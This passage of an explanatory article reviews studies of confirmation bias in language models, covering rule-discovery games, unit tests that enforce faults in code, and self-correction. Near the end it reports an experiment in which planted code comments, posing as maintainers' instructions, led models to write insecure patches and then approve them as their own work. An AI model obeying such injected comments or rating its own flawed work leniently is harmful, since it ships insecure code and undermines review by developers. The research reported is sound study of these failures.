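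Banatt and colleagues then gave models the results of tests that other models had chosen. OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, had found 13 rules when it chose its own tests. It found 19 when given the test results of chatgpt-4o-latest, another OpenAI model, so it was apparently better at drawing conclusions from evidence than at collecting it. Daniel O'Leary's *Confirmation and specificity biases in large language models* (2025) also used the 2-4-6 task. According to Jhaveri and colleagues, this small study compared successive guesses and did not examine which triples the models chose to test.

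### Does confirming cause the failures?

Jhaveri and colleagues found that a higher ratio went with higher success, both among the thinking configurations and among the non-thinking ones. Their calculation included runs with two prompts designed to reduce the bias. For runs with the ordinary prompt alone, the figures in the table give a rank correlation of about 0.7 for the six thinking configurations and 0.8 for the other five. The correlation across all eleven is only about 0.1, because thinking raised success while lowering the ratio.

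Even within each group, the correlation is weak evidence of causation. Gemini 2.5 Pro had both the highest success and the highest ratio among the thinking models, but it is probably also better at thinking of possible rules. Comparing each model's solved games with its unsolved ones avoids this problem, and the results are mixed. Gemini's ratio was 0.85 in the games it solved and 0.56 in those it did not, and three other thinking models also had higher ratios in their solved games. For Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B with thinking, the ratio was slightly lower in the solved games.

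The models might also have done well because they tend to think of some of the hidden rules first. To check this, the researchers gave the three Qwen3 models, in thinking mode, a list of 12 possible rules, told them all were equally likely, and allowed only four tests per game. Across models, prompts and starting triples, the ratio still correlated with success, but only moderately (0.34).

The list also seems to have changed how the models tested. With the ordinary prompt, their ratios were 0.55, 0.87 and 1.00, compared with 0.15, 0.19 and 0.14 in the main experiment. The games were much shorter, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but the difference fits Navarro and Perfors' argument that a player who can see all the alternatives needs positive tests less.

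Klayman and Ha's work raises another doubt, since negative tests are better only for some combinations of guess and rule. Jhaveri and colleagues reply that their hidden rules are generally broad. Most are, but three of the 16 test rules are very narrow: all primes, all cubes and all ending in 1. Suppose a game starts from 89, 67, 2 and the model guesses "all prime numbers" when the rule is "contains a prime". Only a negative test can expose the mistake. If the guess and rule are swapped, only a positive test can. Negative tests improve the model's ratio in both cases.

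The results for different kinds of rule suggest that it matters how narrow the rules are. All six thinking configurations did best on rules about number properties, the group that includes the three narrow ones. Gemini solved 92 per cent of these games but only 40 per cent of those with rules about signs, such as "all negative". If more of the rules had been narrow, the models' habit of choosing confirming tests might have looked like a sensible strategy.

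Errors in judging are a smaller concern. A language model decided whether each guess matched the hidden rule, and one of the researchers agreed with it in 198 of 200 sampled cases. The researcher also agreed with 197 of 200 decisions about whether a triple fitted a guess. It is less certain that the model playing the game was always testing the guess it stated. When the researchers had Qwen3-8B restate its guess ten times from the same point in a game, 82 per cent of the new guesses agreed with the original.

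Unlike Wason's students, the models had to announce a guess before every test, which may itself have encouraged them to test that guess. They also never decided when to stop, so the experiment can't show whether they would settle on a rule too soon, as the students tended to.

### Finding what switches on a machine

Jhaveri and colleagues repeated the experiment with the Blicket test, which developmental psychologists designed to study how children learn about causes. Some of the objects in a room are "blickets", which can switch on a machine. Under an OR rule, any blicket turns the machine on, while an AND rule requires all of them. The researchers added a rule that requires exactly one blicket. The model chooses which objects to place on the machine, sees whether it turns on, and must identify both the blickets and the rule. Each of the 192 games had four or eight objects, two or three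 of which were blickets.

Here a positive test is a set of objects that the model predicts will switch on the machine, and a negative test is a set that it predicts will not. For example, a player who thinks that objects 1, 2 and 3 must all be present can run a negative test by leaving out object 3. If the machine still turns on, the guess is wrong.

The researchers tested nine configurations, leaving out GPT-4o and Gemini. With the ordinary prompt, success ranged from 11 per cent for Qwen3-8B without thinking to 80 per cent for QwQ-32B, and ratios ranged from 0.34 to 1.00. Success and ratio were more clearly linked than in the number game, with a rank correlation of about 0.65 across all nine configurations. Thinking did not always help, as it lowered Qwen3-32B's success from 64 to 57 per cent and its ratio from 1.00 to 0.54.

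A model can also fail because it is biased toward some kinds of rule. In *Language Agents Mirror Human Causal Reasoning Biases*, GX-Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025) found that models reliably inferred OR rules in the Blicket test but struggled with AND rules, even when the evidence for them was as strong or stronger. Human adults have a similar bias. Better tests alone might not fix this, since a model can misread good evidence. GX-Chen and colleagues reduced the bias by having the model generate many hypotheses and narrow them down.

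GPT-5 largely overcame this difficulty in a small version of the task. In *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists* (Samiei, Yiu and colleagues, 2026), adults and six models chose their own tests of four objects, two of which could switch on the machine. GPT-5 identified both the objects and the rule in 22 of 24 AND games and all 24 OR games. Among the adults, 34 of 51 succeeded with the AND rule and 48 of 51 with the OR rule. The other models did worse than the adults on AND games, with scores ranging from 15 of 24 for GPT-5-mini to one for DeepSeek-chat.

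Samiei and colleagues conclude that even strong models generally remain below the best human players on AND rules. But the researchers selected those six players for each rule from people with perfect scores, so no model could have beaten their accuracy. The number of tests used is a more useful comparison. In solved AND games, GPT-5 averaged 10.4 tests, the adults 11.2 and the six selected players 8.5. A player who could halve the 32 possible explanations with every test would need only five. The study measured how much each test narrowed the possibilities, not whether it fitted the player's current guess, so it doesn't show whether GPT-5 favoured positive tests.

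### Some newer models look outside their guesses

*FALSIFYBENCH* (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, 2026) measured this preference in 12 mostly newer models. It uses words instead of numbers, partly because models have very likely seen the 2-4-6 task in their training data. A game might start with "pocketed bat", "skimmer" and "tarsius glis", when the hidden rule is "animal". These are all vertebrates, so the first guess will probably be too narrow. The model can either test three more items or guess the rule on each turn, for up to 20 turns. As in Wason's experiment, it learns whether each guess is right.

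GPT-5.2-Chat solved 75 of the 100 games, and only 27 per cent of its tests were positive, a ratio of roughly 2.7, which is well above any in the number game. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, solved 68 games. The models without extended reasoning solved at most 41, and between 66 and 82 per cent of their tests were positive. The smallest models did poorly even with reasoning, and GPT-5-Nano solved only 12 games.

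These results don't contradict the finding that thinking lowered the ratio in the number game. Jhaveri and colleagues compared the same model with and without thinking, while Bertolazzi and colleagues compared different models, which also differ in size and training. The two studies also used different measures. In the word game, a test counted as negative if the player seemed to intend it as a challenge to its own guess. A separate copy of the same model judged this intention. A human checked samples of that copy's other answers but not these judgments.

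Llama-4-Maverick made nearly seven guesses per game, more than any other model, and about 82 per cent of its tests were positive. As with some of Wason's students, often only the feedback on a guess showed that the model's idea was wrong. The number game gave no feedback on guesses, so it could not have shown this pattern.

Among the 12 models, those that used a larger share of positive tests tended to solve fewer games (rank correlation −0.78). The same pattern appeared within individual models. About 20 per cent of GPT-5.2-Chat's tests were positive in the games it solved, and 50 per cent in those it lost. The researchers' statistical model, which allows for differences between the language models, implies that a typical model would solve about 88 per cent of games using only negative tests and 10 per cent using only positive ones.

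This is stronger evidence than a correlation between models, but it doesn't prove that positive testing caused the failures. When the hidden rule was "artifact", most models solved at most 30 per cent of games and also used the most positive tests. Artifacts include things as different as churches, guitars and missiles, so it may be hard to think of a broader guess to try. The statistical model did not control for differences between categories.

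Bertolazzi and colleagues criticise the earlier studies for not tracking how each guess related to the hidden rule. They had GPT-5-Mini classify this relation for every test. For every model except GPT-5.2-Chat, the guess was too narrow in more than half of the tests, and only a negative test could expose that error. GPT-5.2-Chat's guesses more often partly overlapped the rule.

Its lost games also show that seeking disproof is not enough if the model looks for the wrong kind of rule. In 92 per cent of them, it made at least one guess about the words themselves, such as their first letters or number of vowels, instead of the things they name. (Lost games tend to last longer, which gives a model more chances to make such a guess.)

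GPT-5.2-Chat is no longer among the strongest models, so its success rate is probably a poor guide to what the best current models can do. Like Wason's task, the word game also rewards testing outside one's guess, because its designers chose starting items that invite overly narrow guesses. A model that had learned only this habit would do well at the game but would miss errors like the one in the leap-year function.

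## Do a model's unit tests repeat the mistakes in the code?

When a model has seen faulty code, its tests tend to enforce the fault more often than they expose it. A model writing a unit test has to supply the expected result, which models did not have to do in the games of the last section. When the code already exists, the easiest way to get that result is to work out what the code returns.

Three studies from 2026 measured how much mistakes in code harm the tests that models write for it. One used mistakes that developers had made, another used faulty programs that models had written, and the third used faults that the researchers had planted. These differences help separate the possible causes.

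### Older tools and early studies

The problem is older than language models. EvoSuite, which generates tests for Java code, uses the code's current behaviour as the expected result, so its tests can't reveal a mistake in the original logic. Language models looked more promising because they can also infer the code's purpose from its names and comments.

Konstantinou, Degiovanni and Papadakis (2024), in *Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?*, showed four models a Java method (a named piece of code that does one job) and a test, and asked whether the test's expected result was correct. In one comparison, the expected result was always correct, but some of the methods contained a planted fault. When the prompt also included the surrounding code, GPT-4o-mini accepted 60 per cent of the expected results when the method was correct and 47 per cent when it was faulty. The other three models'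 rates fell by 7 to 16 percentage points.

The models also relied on names. The researchers took tests that developers had written and replaced names such as "shouldThrowForExistingPath" and "path" with "test0" and "var0". GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell by 13 to 15 points, depending on the prompt, presumably because it had been inferring what the developers intended from the original names.

In the same year, Huang and colleagues had 11 models write tests for programming problems and measured the share that passed when run on a correct program. When the models were given only the task description, 72 per cent of the tests passed. Adding a correct program to the prompt raised the figure to 74 per cent, while adding a faulty one lowered it to 47 per cent. The researchers also examined GPT-4's wrong tests on one set of problems. Of those written from a description and a faulty program, nearly all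 had a wrong expected result and very few had an unsuitable input.

We can't tell from these figures how many of the wrong tests repeated the program's fault, since some may have been invalid instead. Huang and colleagues tried to count the tests that repeated the fault, but Zhao and colleagues showed that their count was far too high. The two groups disagree about the size of the effect, but both found that faulty code leads models to write worse tests.

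### Bugs from real Java projects

Zhao and colleagues used 318 faulty methods, containing 233 different bugs, from Defects4J, a public collection of bugs that developers made and later fixed in 17 Java projects. Eleven models wrote tests for each method, and two did so both with and without step-by-step reasoning, making 13 configurations. The prompt included the method and some of the code around it, but no separate statement of what the method should do. The researchers then repeated the experiment with the developers' fixed version in the prompt, and ran every test on both versions.

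One of the bugs, Lang-14, is in a method that checks whether two pieces of text are the same. Java has several types of text object, including String, for text that never changes, and StringBuilder, for text that a program is still assembling. The method should compare only the characters, so "abc" as a String should equal "abc" as a StringBuilder. The faulty version uses String's own comparison, which treats anything other than another String as unequal. A model given this version wrote a test for this case, which was a good choice, but gave "not equal" as the expected result. The test therefore passes on the faulty method and fails on the repaired one.

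The table shows the averages across the 13 configurations. It includes a control condition in which the models saw the surrounding code but neither version of the method.

| What the model saw | Fault-enforcing (% of all tests) | Fault-revealing (% of all tests) | Fault-enforcing tests as a share of both kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The faulty method | 3.84 | 2.98 | 57% |
| Neither version | 1.62 | 2.52 | 40% |
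| The fixed method | 0.46 | 8.51 | 5% |

Most tests neither enforced nor revealed the fault. With the faulty method in the prompt, about 58 per cent were uninformative and 16 per cent were invalid. But each model wrote around 11 tests per method, so even a small percentage of tests could affect many methods. On average, 62 of the 318 methods received at least one fault-enforcing test, and 45 received at least one fault-revealing test.

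Comparing results for the faulty and the fixed method exaggerates the harm that faulty code does, because a model that merely copied the fixed code's behaviour would write correct expected results. The 8.51 per cent is therefore an upper limit. Nobody could reach it this way in practice, because a programmer who had the fixed code would not need the test to find the bug.

The control condition, which hides the method from the model, makes a fairer comparison but leaves the model with little information. This cut the number of fault-enforcing tests by about half. It slightly reduced fault-revealing tests, but spread them over more methods. Models that couldn't see the method exposed the bug in 55 methods on average, ten more than models that could. But they guessed badly, and only 57 per cent of their tests passed on either version.

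Fault-enforcing and fault-revealing tests both use an input on which the faulty and fixed methods behave differently, and they differ only in the result they expect. Their combined share is therefore a rough measure of how often models chose an input that could expose the bug, whatever result they expected. It was 6.8 per cent of tests when the models saw the faulty method, 4.1 per cent when they saw neither version, and 9.0 per cent when they saw the fixed one. The true shares are probably higher, because some invalid tests use such inputs too. Models that saw the faulty method thus chose these inputs more often than models that saw neither version.

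Models that saw the faulty method chose fewer inputs that could tell the two versions apart than models that saw the fixed one. This is probably because fixed code often has a line for the special case, which suggests a test for it, just as the clause about centuries in the Gregorian leap-year rule suggests trying 1900. But the expected results changed far more than the inputs. Among the tests that could tell the two versions apart, 5 per cent had the faulty answer as their expected result when the model saw the fixed method, and 57 per cent did when it saw the faulty one.

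Zhao and colleagues looked for the same effect in the probabilities that models assign to text. A language model gives each possible next token a probability, so researchers can measure how likely it finds a complete test by averaging the logarithms of those probabilities:

S(T, C) = (1/n) × [log P(t₁ | C) + log P(t₂ | C, t₁) + … + log P(tₙ | C, t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)]

Here T is a test with tokens t₁ to tₙ, and C is the code in the prompt. A score closer to zero means that the test is more likely under the model. Three open models scored tests written by other developers' models, to keep the scores from favoring a model's own style.

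With DeepSeek-V3 as the scorer, fault-enforcing tests averaged −1.21 after the faulty code and −1.31 after the fixed code. Fault-revealing tests scored higher after the fixed code, averaging −1.23 compared with −1.30 after the faulty code. These differences are per token, so they add up over a whole test. For a 100-token test, a difference of 0.10 makes the test about 22,000 times as likely after one version of the code as after the other. The other two scorers showed the same pattern.

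This confirms that the code changes which tests the model is likely to write, before any tool has run or filtered them. It does not explain why. Almost any model that can read code should assign a higher probability to a test that agrees with the code.

### Are better models more easily misled?

Zhao and colleagues found that the configurations that wrote the most fault-revealing tests from fixed code also wrote the most fault-enforcing tests from faulty code (correlation 0.90). A model that is good at working out what code does will write tests that accurately describe the code's behavior, including any faults.

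Part of that correlation arises because some models wrote more tests than others, and a model that writes more tests will tend to write more of every kind. From the faulty code, Qwen3-Plus produced 4,857 tests and o4-mini produced 2,500. Using shares of tests instead of counts lowers the correlation to 0.72, which is still strong, but the sample is small, with 13 configurations, and two models appear in it twice.

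Step-by-step reasoning did not protect the models. All seven configurations that used it wrote more fault-enforcing than fault-revealing tests when they saw faulty code, while only two of the other six did. Huang and colleagues, however, found no strong link between how well a model wrote code and how badly faulty code misled it. They tested older models and measured skill at writing programs, which may differ from skill at testing them. These results leave it unclear whether the problem will shrink or grow as models improve, and today's strongest models are well ahead of any in either study.

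### Writing the code first

In the Defects4J experiments, the models wrote tests for code containing human programmers' mistakes. Konstantinou and colleagues studied a case closer to everyday use of a coding assistant, in which a user asks a model for a program and then, in the same conversation, for tests of it.

To collect faulty programs, the researchers first had five models, including GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, each write ten solutions to every task in three standard collections of Python problems. They kept programs that ran normally but gave some wrong answers, discarded any that failed more than half of the reference tests, and chose the program for each task whose mistakes were hardest to catch. To recreate the conversation, they inserted that program as the model's earlier reply and asked for tests. For comparison, they also asked for tests in a fresh session where the model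 received only the task description.

Tests written from the description alone caught about 25 per cent of the faults, while tests written after the faulty code caught about 14 per cent. All five models did worse when the faulty code came first, by 8 to 18 percentage points. Both rates are low partly because the faults chosen were difficult. Hamidi and colleagues, who collected faulty programs in a similar way, found that almost any test would expose the faults in 43,272 of the 73,785 programs they started with. A model that tests its own code will therefore catch many ordinary mistakes, and the comparison concerns the harder ones that remain.

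Models seem to have made little use of the description when they could also see the code. When Konstantinou and colleagues gave models both in a fresh session, the tests caught only about 2 percentage points more faults than tests written from the code alone, and the difference was not statistically significant for any model. On one collection of problems, the researchers removed details from the descriptions, made the wording vague or disrupted the formatting. Tests written from these damaged descriptions alone still caught 11 to 14 percentage points more faults than tests written with both the description and the code.

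Prompting the models to reason more did not remove the disadvantage of showing them the code. In one variant, they reasoned step by step about what the program should do before writing the tests. In another, they wrote tests, answered questions meant to expose mistakes in them, and revised them. In both variants, the tests caught about 13 percentage points fewer faults than tests written from the description alone. With the checking questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote 7,789 tests, compared with 4,374 from the description alone, but the larger set caught fewer faults.

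Line coverage could not explain the difference either, since it was nearly the same in both conditions. How often the tests triggered a fault, whether or not they detected it, is a better clue. The tests written from the description caught the most faults but often triggered the fewest. In many cases, tests by models that had seen the code triggered the fault at least as often but checked for the wrong answer. This fits the Java results, where the models' inputs were also less of a problem than their expected results.

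The experiment included only faulty programs, so it can't show what testers lose by hiding code that happens to be correct. Huang and colleagues' figures suggest they lose little accuracy if they have a good description.

### Tests that stay in a project

A fault-enforcing test does further harm if a project keeps it. Charoosaei and colleagues studied this using 145 pull requests (proposed code changes) from the large Python projects SciPy (scientific computing), Qiskit (quantum computing) and pandas (data analysis). They planted small faults in the changed code, one at a time, and kept those that the project's existing tests missed but that Claude Haiku 4.5 could expose when shown both the correct and faulty versions. They then gave the same model the code from before the pull request and the faulty version of the changed code, and asked it to write a test for the changed lines.

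| Project | Fault-enforcing | Fault-revealing | Uninformative | Invalid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciPy | 16.9% | 2.6% | 64.6% | 15.9% |
| Qiskit | 8.4% | 2.4% | 69.5% | 19.7% |
| pandas | 16.9% | 4.8% | 41.4% | 37.0% |

There were between 3.5 and 6.5 times as many fault-enforcing tests as fault-revealing ones. In 92 of the 145 pull requests, at least one planted fault led to a fault-enforcing test.

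This ratio is much higher than in the Java study, and the procedure probably accounts for some of the difference. The model could run its test and revise it up to six times, and it stopped when the test covered the changed lines and passed on the faulty code. This rule, which many test generators share, excludes fault-revealing tests. The fault-revealing tests in the table still failed on the faulty code after the last attempt. An ordinary tool would have discarded them, but the researchers kept them to see what such tools lose. The table doesn't show how many other tests exposed the fault before the model "repaired" them.

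Some of the fault-enforcing tests would look odd to anyone who knew what the function was for. One planted fault in SciPy reversed a check for a missing setting, so calling the function in the normal way caused an error. The model wrote a test that required this error. Depending on the project, between 37 and 57 per cent of the fault-enforcing tests expected an error, compared with 3 to 9 per cent of the fault-revealing ones. Even without these cases, there were 2.6 to 4.3 times as many fault-enforcing tests as fault-revealing ones.

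To see whether the tests would last, Charoosaei and colleagues replanted each fault in later versions of the project, covering up to 49 further pull requests, and reran its test. By the end, 83 to 91 per cent of the fault-enforcing tests still passed on the faulty code and failed on the correct code. Nearly all the others dropped out because developers had rewritten the lines that contained the fault. The fault was exposed in only seven cases out of 2,480 tests.

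A test with a fixed expected answer will keep giving the same result while the code it tests stays the same, so the 83 to 91 per cent mostly measures how rarely developers rewrote those lines. It doesn't show that the faults would have survived, because the researchers put them back each time. A better guide to their survival is whether the developers' own tests would have caught them at some later point. Those tests would have caught 36 per cent of the faults in SciPy, but only 6 per cent in Qiskit and 8 per cent in pandas. In the meantime, a test that enforced a fault would have failed for anyone who corrected that fault.

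### When the model knows about the bug

Models do much better when somebody tells them what went wrong. In *LLM vs. Human Unit Tests*, Vathana, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) gave Gemini 2.5 Flash a description of each of 29 real bugs from Python projects, the patch that fixed it, and the surrounding code. The model's tests exposed 20 of the 29 bugs, while the projects' existing human-written tests exposed five.

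One function reads the times at which subtitles should appear. The human-written test used ordinary values such as "10", "3.5" and "7s", and a couple of invalid ones. The model's test used ".5s", with no digit before the decimal point, and included a comment that the faulty version probably could not read it. The model already suspected where the function would fail, so it could test that case directly.

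The comparison doesn't show that the model is a better tester than people. The human testers wrote their tests without the bug in mind. Their tests were also at a disadvantage because developers usually fix the bugs their tests catch, so those bugs usually don't get into a collection like this one. Vathana and colleagues acknowledge the unequal information and say that a fair comparison would give human testers the same material. They also say that the model's advantage disappears without information about the bug, although they did not measure how well it detects faults without that information.

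The result does show that a model can write fault-revealing tests when it has a reliable source for the expected result. These tests can check that a known bug does not return, but they don't help find a bug that nobody has noticed. Even when given the patch, the model missed nine of the 29.

### Why the tests agree with the code

The simplest explanation is that the model takes the expected result from the code in its prompt, and the evidence for this is strong. In the Java study, replacing the faulty method with the fixed one changed the result the tests expected, even with the same model and instructions. In Konstantinou and colleagues' study, adding the code to a task description reduced the number of faults the tests caught. In both studies, the tests often used an input that could expose the fault but expected the wrong result.

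Basing tests on the code can be reasonable, even if they then repeat its mistakes. If the model has no other statement of what the code should do, the code is its best evidence, and even faulty code gives the right output for most inputs. The tests will be wrong only for the inputs that could expose the fault. This approach is harder to justify when the model also has a description of what the code should do and follows the code where the two conflict.

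The convention of treating existing code as correct probably adds to the problem. Tools such as EvoSuite follow it because they are meant to protect code against later changes, and "write unit tests for this code" can reasonably be read as a request for the same kind of test. Models may also have learned the convention from their training data, since the tests in public projects mostly pass on the code that accompanies them. A tool that discards or rewrites every failing test, as in the pull-request study, enforces the convention. Charoosaei and colleagues did not separate the effect of discarding or rewriting failing tests from the effect of seeing faulty code.

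The other two studies show that such a rule is not necessary. Konstantinou and colleagues let the models repair only tests that did not compile, and in their main comparison Zhao and colleagues kept every test, whether it passed or failed. Feedback can still make matters worse. In a further experiment, when tests failed to run, Zhao and colleagues gave the models the error messages and asked them to correct the tests. After three rounds with the faulty method in the prompt, each configuration had gained an average of about 32 fault-enforcing tests and 18 fault-revealing ones.

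Zhao and colleagues also instructed the models to look for mistakes in the method and then write tests as though those mistakes had been fixed. The models wrote more tests, but the proportions barely changed, with 3.85 per cent fault-enforcing and 3.06 per cent fault-revealing. Telling a model to doubt the code does not help much if it fails to notice the bug, because it still has to get its expected results from somewhere. Replacing the method with a written description of its purpose worked better.

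A model might also misunderstand the task in the same way when writing the program and when writing the tests. If it believes that every fourth year is a leap year, for example, it would repeat that mistake in the tests even if it never saw the code. This can't be the main cause of the difference between tests written with and without the code, since the misunderstanding would affect both. It could help explain why tests written from the task description still missed three quarters of the faults in Konstantinou and colleagues' study, although some of those tests may have used the wrong inputs.

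Hamidi and colleagues' results suggest more directly that the code and tests share a misunderstanding of the task. After finding that tests often triggered a fault without detecting it, they hid the code and had models work out the expected results from the task description. Detection improved by only about 6.6 per cent on average, so most of the faults that the tests triggered still went undetected. Seeing the code was evidently not the only problem, because models had already written faulty programs for these tasks, and if a task is hard to program correctly, its correct answers are likely to be hard to predict too.

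Similarly, in the Java study, 1.62 per cent of the models' tests enforced the fault even when the models saw neither version of the method. Some of the developers' mistakes may be ones that a model would also make if it had to guess. The surrounding code may also have reflected the same mistaken idea, or the models may have remembered the faulty code from their training data, because Defects4J has been public since 2014.

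There is little sign of the last explanation, that a model favours its own work, in the tests models write, though something like it may happen when they review their own answers. People wrote the bugs in Defects4J, so a model can repeat a mistake it didn't make. Huang and colleagues found that switching from correct to faulty code lowered the accuracy of a model's tests by 17.1 percentage points when the code came from elsewhere, but by only 8.5 points when the model had written it.

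That is the opposite of what favouritism would produce, but in 12 of the 33 combinations of model and problem set, the model's own code misled it more. A model's own mistakes may also differ from other people's in ways unrelated to authorship, such as how obvious they are.

Konstantinou and colleagues avoided this difficulty by using the same faulty programs in two settings. The program appeared either as the model's own earlier reply in the conversation or as part of the material in a fresh session. If models were biased toward their own code, the tests should have been clearly worse in the first setting. For each of the five models, the loss compared with tests written from the description alone differed by at most 3 percentage points between the settings, and for three of them it was slightly smaller when the code appeared to be the model's own.

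## Does a model find its own errors when it looks again?

The simplest way for a model to check an answer is to reread it without tests, tools or outside information. The model may then keep a wrong answer, as someone with a confirmation bias would, or replace a right answer with a wrong one. In 2023, the second error was the main problem.

### Second looks in 2023

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, had models answer a question, review the answer, and then answer again using the review. They called this intrinsic self-correction, because the model gets no outside feedback. On a sample of 200 school maths problems, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5 per cent to 91.5 after one round and 89 after two. GPT-3.5's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge fell from 75.8 to 38.1 per cent in a single round.

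Earlier studies had reported large gains from the same procedure, but they had used the correct answers to decide when the model should stop. With that help, GPT-3.5's accuracy on the everyday questions rose from 75.8 to 89.7 per cent. Much of this gain could come from guessing. Each question has five options, so a model that guessed up to twice more after a wrong answer, without repeating a rejected option, would fix half its mistakes by luck and reach 87.9 per cent.

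Other gains came from poor first prompts. In one writing task, the review prompt contained instructions that the first prompt left out. When Huang, Chen and colleagues added them to the first prompt, the first answers scored 81.8, and self-correction lowered the score to 75.1.

These models did revise their answers when asked to check them. GPT-3.5 changed about a quarter of its answers to the maths problems, and more of them went from right to wrong than from wrong to right. A request to look for problems may suggest that there is one, and a model that can't tell whether its answer is right has little other information to use in deciding whether to change it.

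### Most reflections leave the answer unchanged

Reasoning models often reach an answer partway through their written reasoning, or trace, and then keep checking it. *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) examined this checking in eight models, using 3,427 traces from each on five sets of maths problems. Another language model marked every line in the traces that gave an answer. Four people checked 426 of these markings and accepted 94 per cent.

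The researchers treated the text between one answer and the next as a reflection, and used a program to grade both answers. Over 90 per cent of reflections ended with the same answer they started from, whether it was right or wrong. For most models, under 2 per cent of reflections turned a wrong answer into a right one.

An unchanged answer is the correct outcome when the first answer was right, so it may not be a sign of confirmation bias. One of the models, Qwen3-8B, got 81.2 per cent of its first answers right and 84.7 per cent of its final ones. For 1,000 problems, that means 812 right first answers and 188 wrong ones. The table shows how four imaginary reviewers might treat them.

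| Reviewer | Right answers kept, of 812 | Wrong answers corrected, of 188 | Answers left unchanged | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 812 | 188 | 81.2% | 100% |
| Approves everything | 812 | 0 | 100% | 81.2% |
| Cautious | 812 | 35 | 96.5% | 84.7% |
| Bolder | 792 | 55 | 92.5% | 84.7% |

Even the perfect reviewer leaves most answers unchanged. The cautious and bolder reviewers both match Qwen3-8B's final accuracy, so that figure can't show how many answers a model changed from right to wrong. The column for wrong answers is the one that matters for bias. The number of answers Qwen3-8B corrected, minus the number it changed from right to wrong, equals 19 per cent of its wrong first answers. For the other seven models, the figure is between 7 and 17 per cent.

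That is a poor record, but "under 2 per cent" makes it look worse than it is. That figure is a share of all reflections, and models reflect most on easy problems. Magistral Small, for example, stated an answer about nine times per trace on the easiest set and four times on one of the hardest. Many of the reflections that changed nothing were therefore repeated checks of correct answers to easy problems.

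The marking of answers had an error rate of about 6 per cent, which is larger than the share of corrections it was meant to detect, and this adds some uncertainty to the count. The count also excludes errors that a model noticed before it first reached an answer, and reasoning models may do most of their correcting at that stage.

Kang and colleagues also tried stopping Qwen3-8B as soon as it gave an answer, before it reflected on it. This saved 30 per cent of its tokens but lowered accuracy from 84.7 to 80.9 per cent, or about a quarter more wrong answers, so the reflections had helped somewhat.

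A model's repeated checks of its answer may do more good as training material. Training two smaller models on traces with six answers instead of one raised their accuracy by about 4 percentage points, almost all of it from better first answers. Adding more examples of successful corrections to the training data did not make the models better at correcting themselves.

In some reflections, a model does little more than declare its work correct. *Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a model counts the ways to shelve three maths books and five English books so that each subject stays together. At one point the model double-checks its work, calculates 6 × 3! × 5! = 4,320, and writes that this is correct. The right answer is 1,440, because the two blocks of books can be arranged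 in only two orders, not six.

Liu and colleagues suppressed many such checks by blocking the word "Wait" wherever the model was unsure whether to write it. This made traces 8 to 19 per cent shorter, with about the same accuracy. *FoE* (2026) likewise found that reflection removed very few of the errors in a trace. Some apparent corrections reworded a step without changing the reasoning that followed.

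### Leniency towards one's own work

When a model fails to correct its own wrong answer, it may be unable to detect the mistake, or it may be able to detect it but still leave it uncorrected. One way to distinguish these cases is to show the model the same mistake and attribute it to someone else.

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, planted errors either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished reply, then let the model continue. In one example, which asked for 1 + 1, the model pointed out the mistake when "The answer is 3" was in the user's message, but stopped without correcting it when the same sentence was already in its own reply.

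Tsui's measure of this "blind spot" is

1 − (success rate when the error is the model's own) / (success rate when the error is the user's)

The 14 models Tsui tested, none of which used extended reasoning, had an average blind spot of 64.5 per cent. The blind spot is how much less often a model recovers from errors in its own reply than from the same errors in the user's message. For example, a model that recovers from 80 per cent of errors in the user's message and 28 per cent in its own reply has a blind spot of 65 per cent. Lack of knowledge can't explain the gap, since the models corrected the same errors when they appeared in the user's message.

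Reasoning models had little or no blind spot. On school maths problems, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B reached the right answer 92 per cent of the time when the error was in its own reply and 89 per cent when it was in the user's message. Training data probably explains much of the difference between these models and older ones. Ordinary collections of example answers contain almost no examples of a writer noticing a mistake, while traces from reasoning models are full of them. Adding the word "Wait" after the error cut the older models' blind spot by 89 per cent, although the word gives no information about the answer.

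However, Tsui had planted these errors, and many were obvious. A further experiment used mistakes that models had made themselves and left uncorrected. When the same mistakes appeared as someone else's, the models caught only 4 to 11 per cent of them. They may not have known enough to catch the rest. Models are lenient with their own errors, but this seems to explain only a small part of the errors they leave in place.

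It can still matter when a model has to approve finished work. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, had models write patches, or small code changes, and rate them in three formats:

- **Same turn:** the model writes the patch and rates it within one reply.
- **Previous turn:** the patch stands in the conversation as the model's earlier reply, and the user then asks for a rating.
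- **Baseline, or other-attributed:** the patch appears in the user's message in a fresh conversation, with nothing to suggest that the model wrote it.

For code correctness, the patches were meant to fix reported problems in real software projects, and a patch counted as working if it passed the project's tests. The researchers measured the probability that a working patch was rated above a failing one. When GPT-5 rated its own patches, this probability was 0.99 in the baseline, 0.92 in the previous-turn format and 0.89 in the same-turn format. So a failing patch was rated above a working one in about 1 of 100 comparisons in a fresh conversation, and in about 11 of 100 when GPT-5 rated the patch straight after writing it.

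Ratings rose mainly for the failing patches, perhaps partly because working patches already had high ratings and less room to rise. Either way, the reviewer became worse at spotting failing patches.

In a second experiment, the researchers planted code comments that looked like maintainers' instructions to use unsafe practices, such as writing database queries that an attacker could hijack. They kept the cases in which the model followed the instructions and wrote an insecure patch, then asked it whether to approve the patch. In one setting, the model was five times as likely as in the baseline to approve a patch presented as its own work.

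The leniency came from the patch's place in the conversation. Telling a model in a fresh conversation that it had written the patch typically moved the average risk rating by no more than half a point out of ten. Giving Claude Sonnet 4 more room to reason did not consistently reduce the leniency. This is compatible with Tsui's finding that reasoning models could correct an error while still working on the problem, because Khullar and colleagues asked for a verdict on work that the model had already finished.

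A developer could easily miss the problem, because the usual way to evaluate a reviewer is to have it rate a fixed set of patches, often from other models. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches in the same-turn and previous-turn formats, as though it had written them, its score stayed at 0.99. The developer might then decide to accept every patch rated 7 or higher, because few failing patches in the set are rated that highly. When the reviewer rates its own patches, more of the failing ones will reach 7. Only a trial in which each model reviews what it has just written would reveal this.

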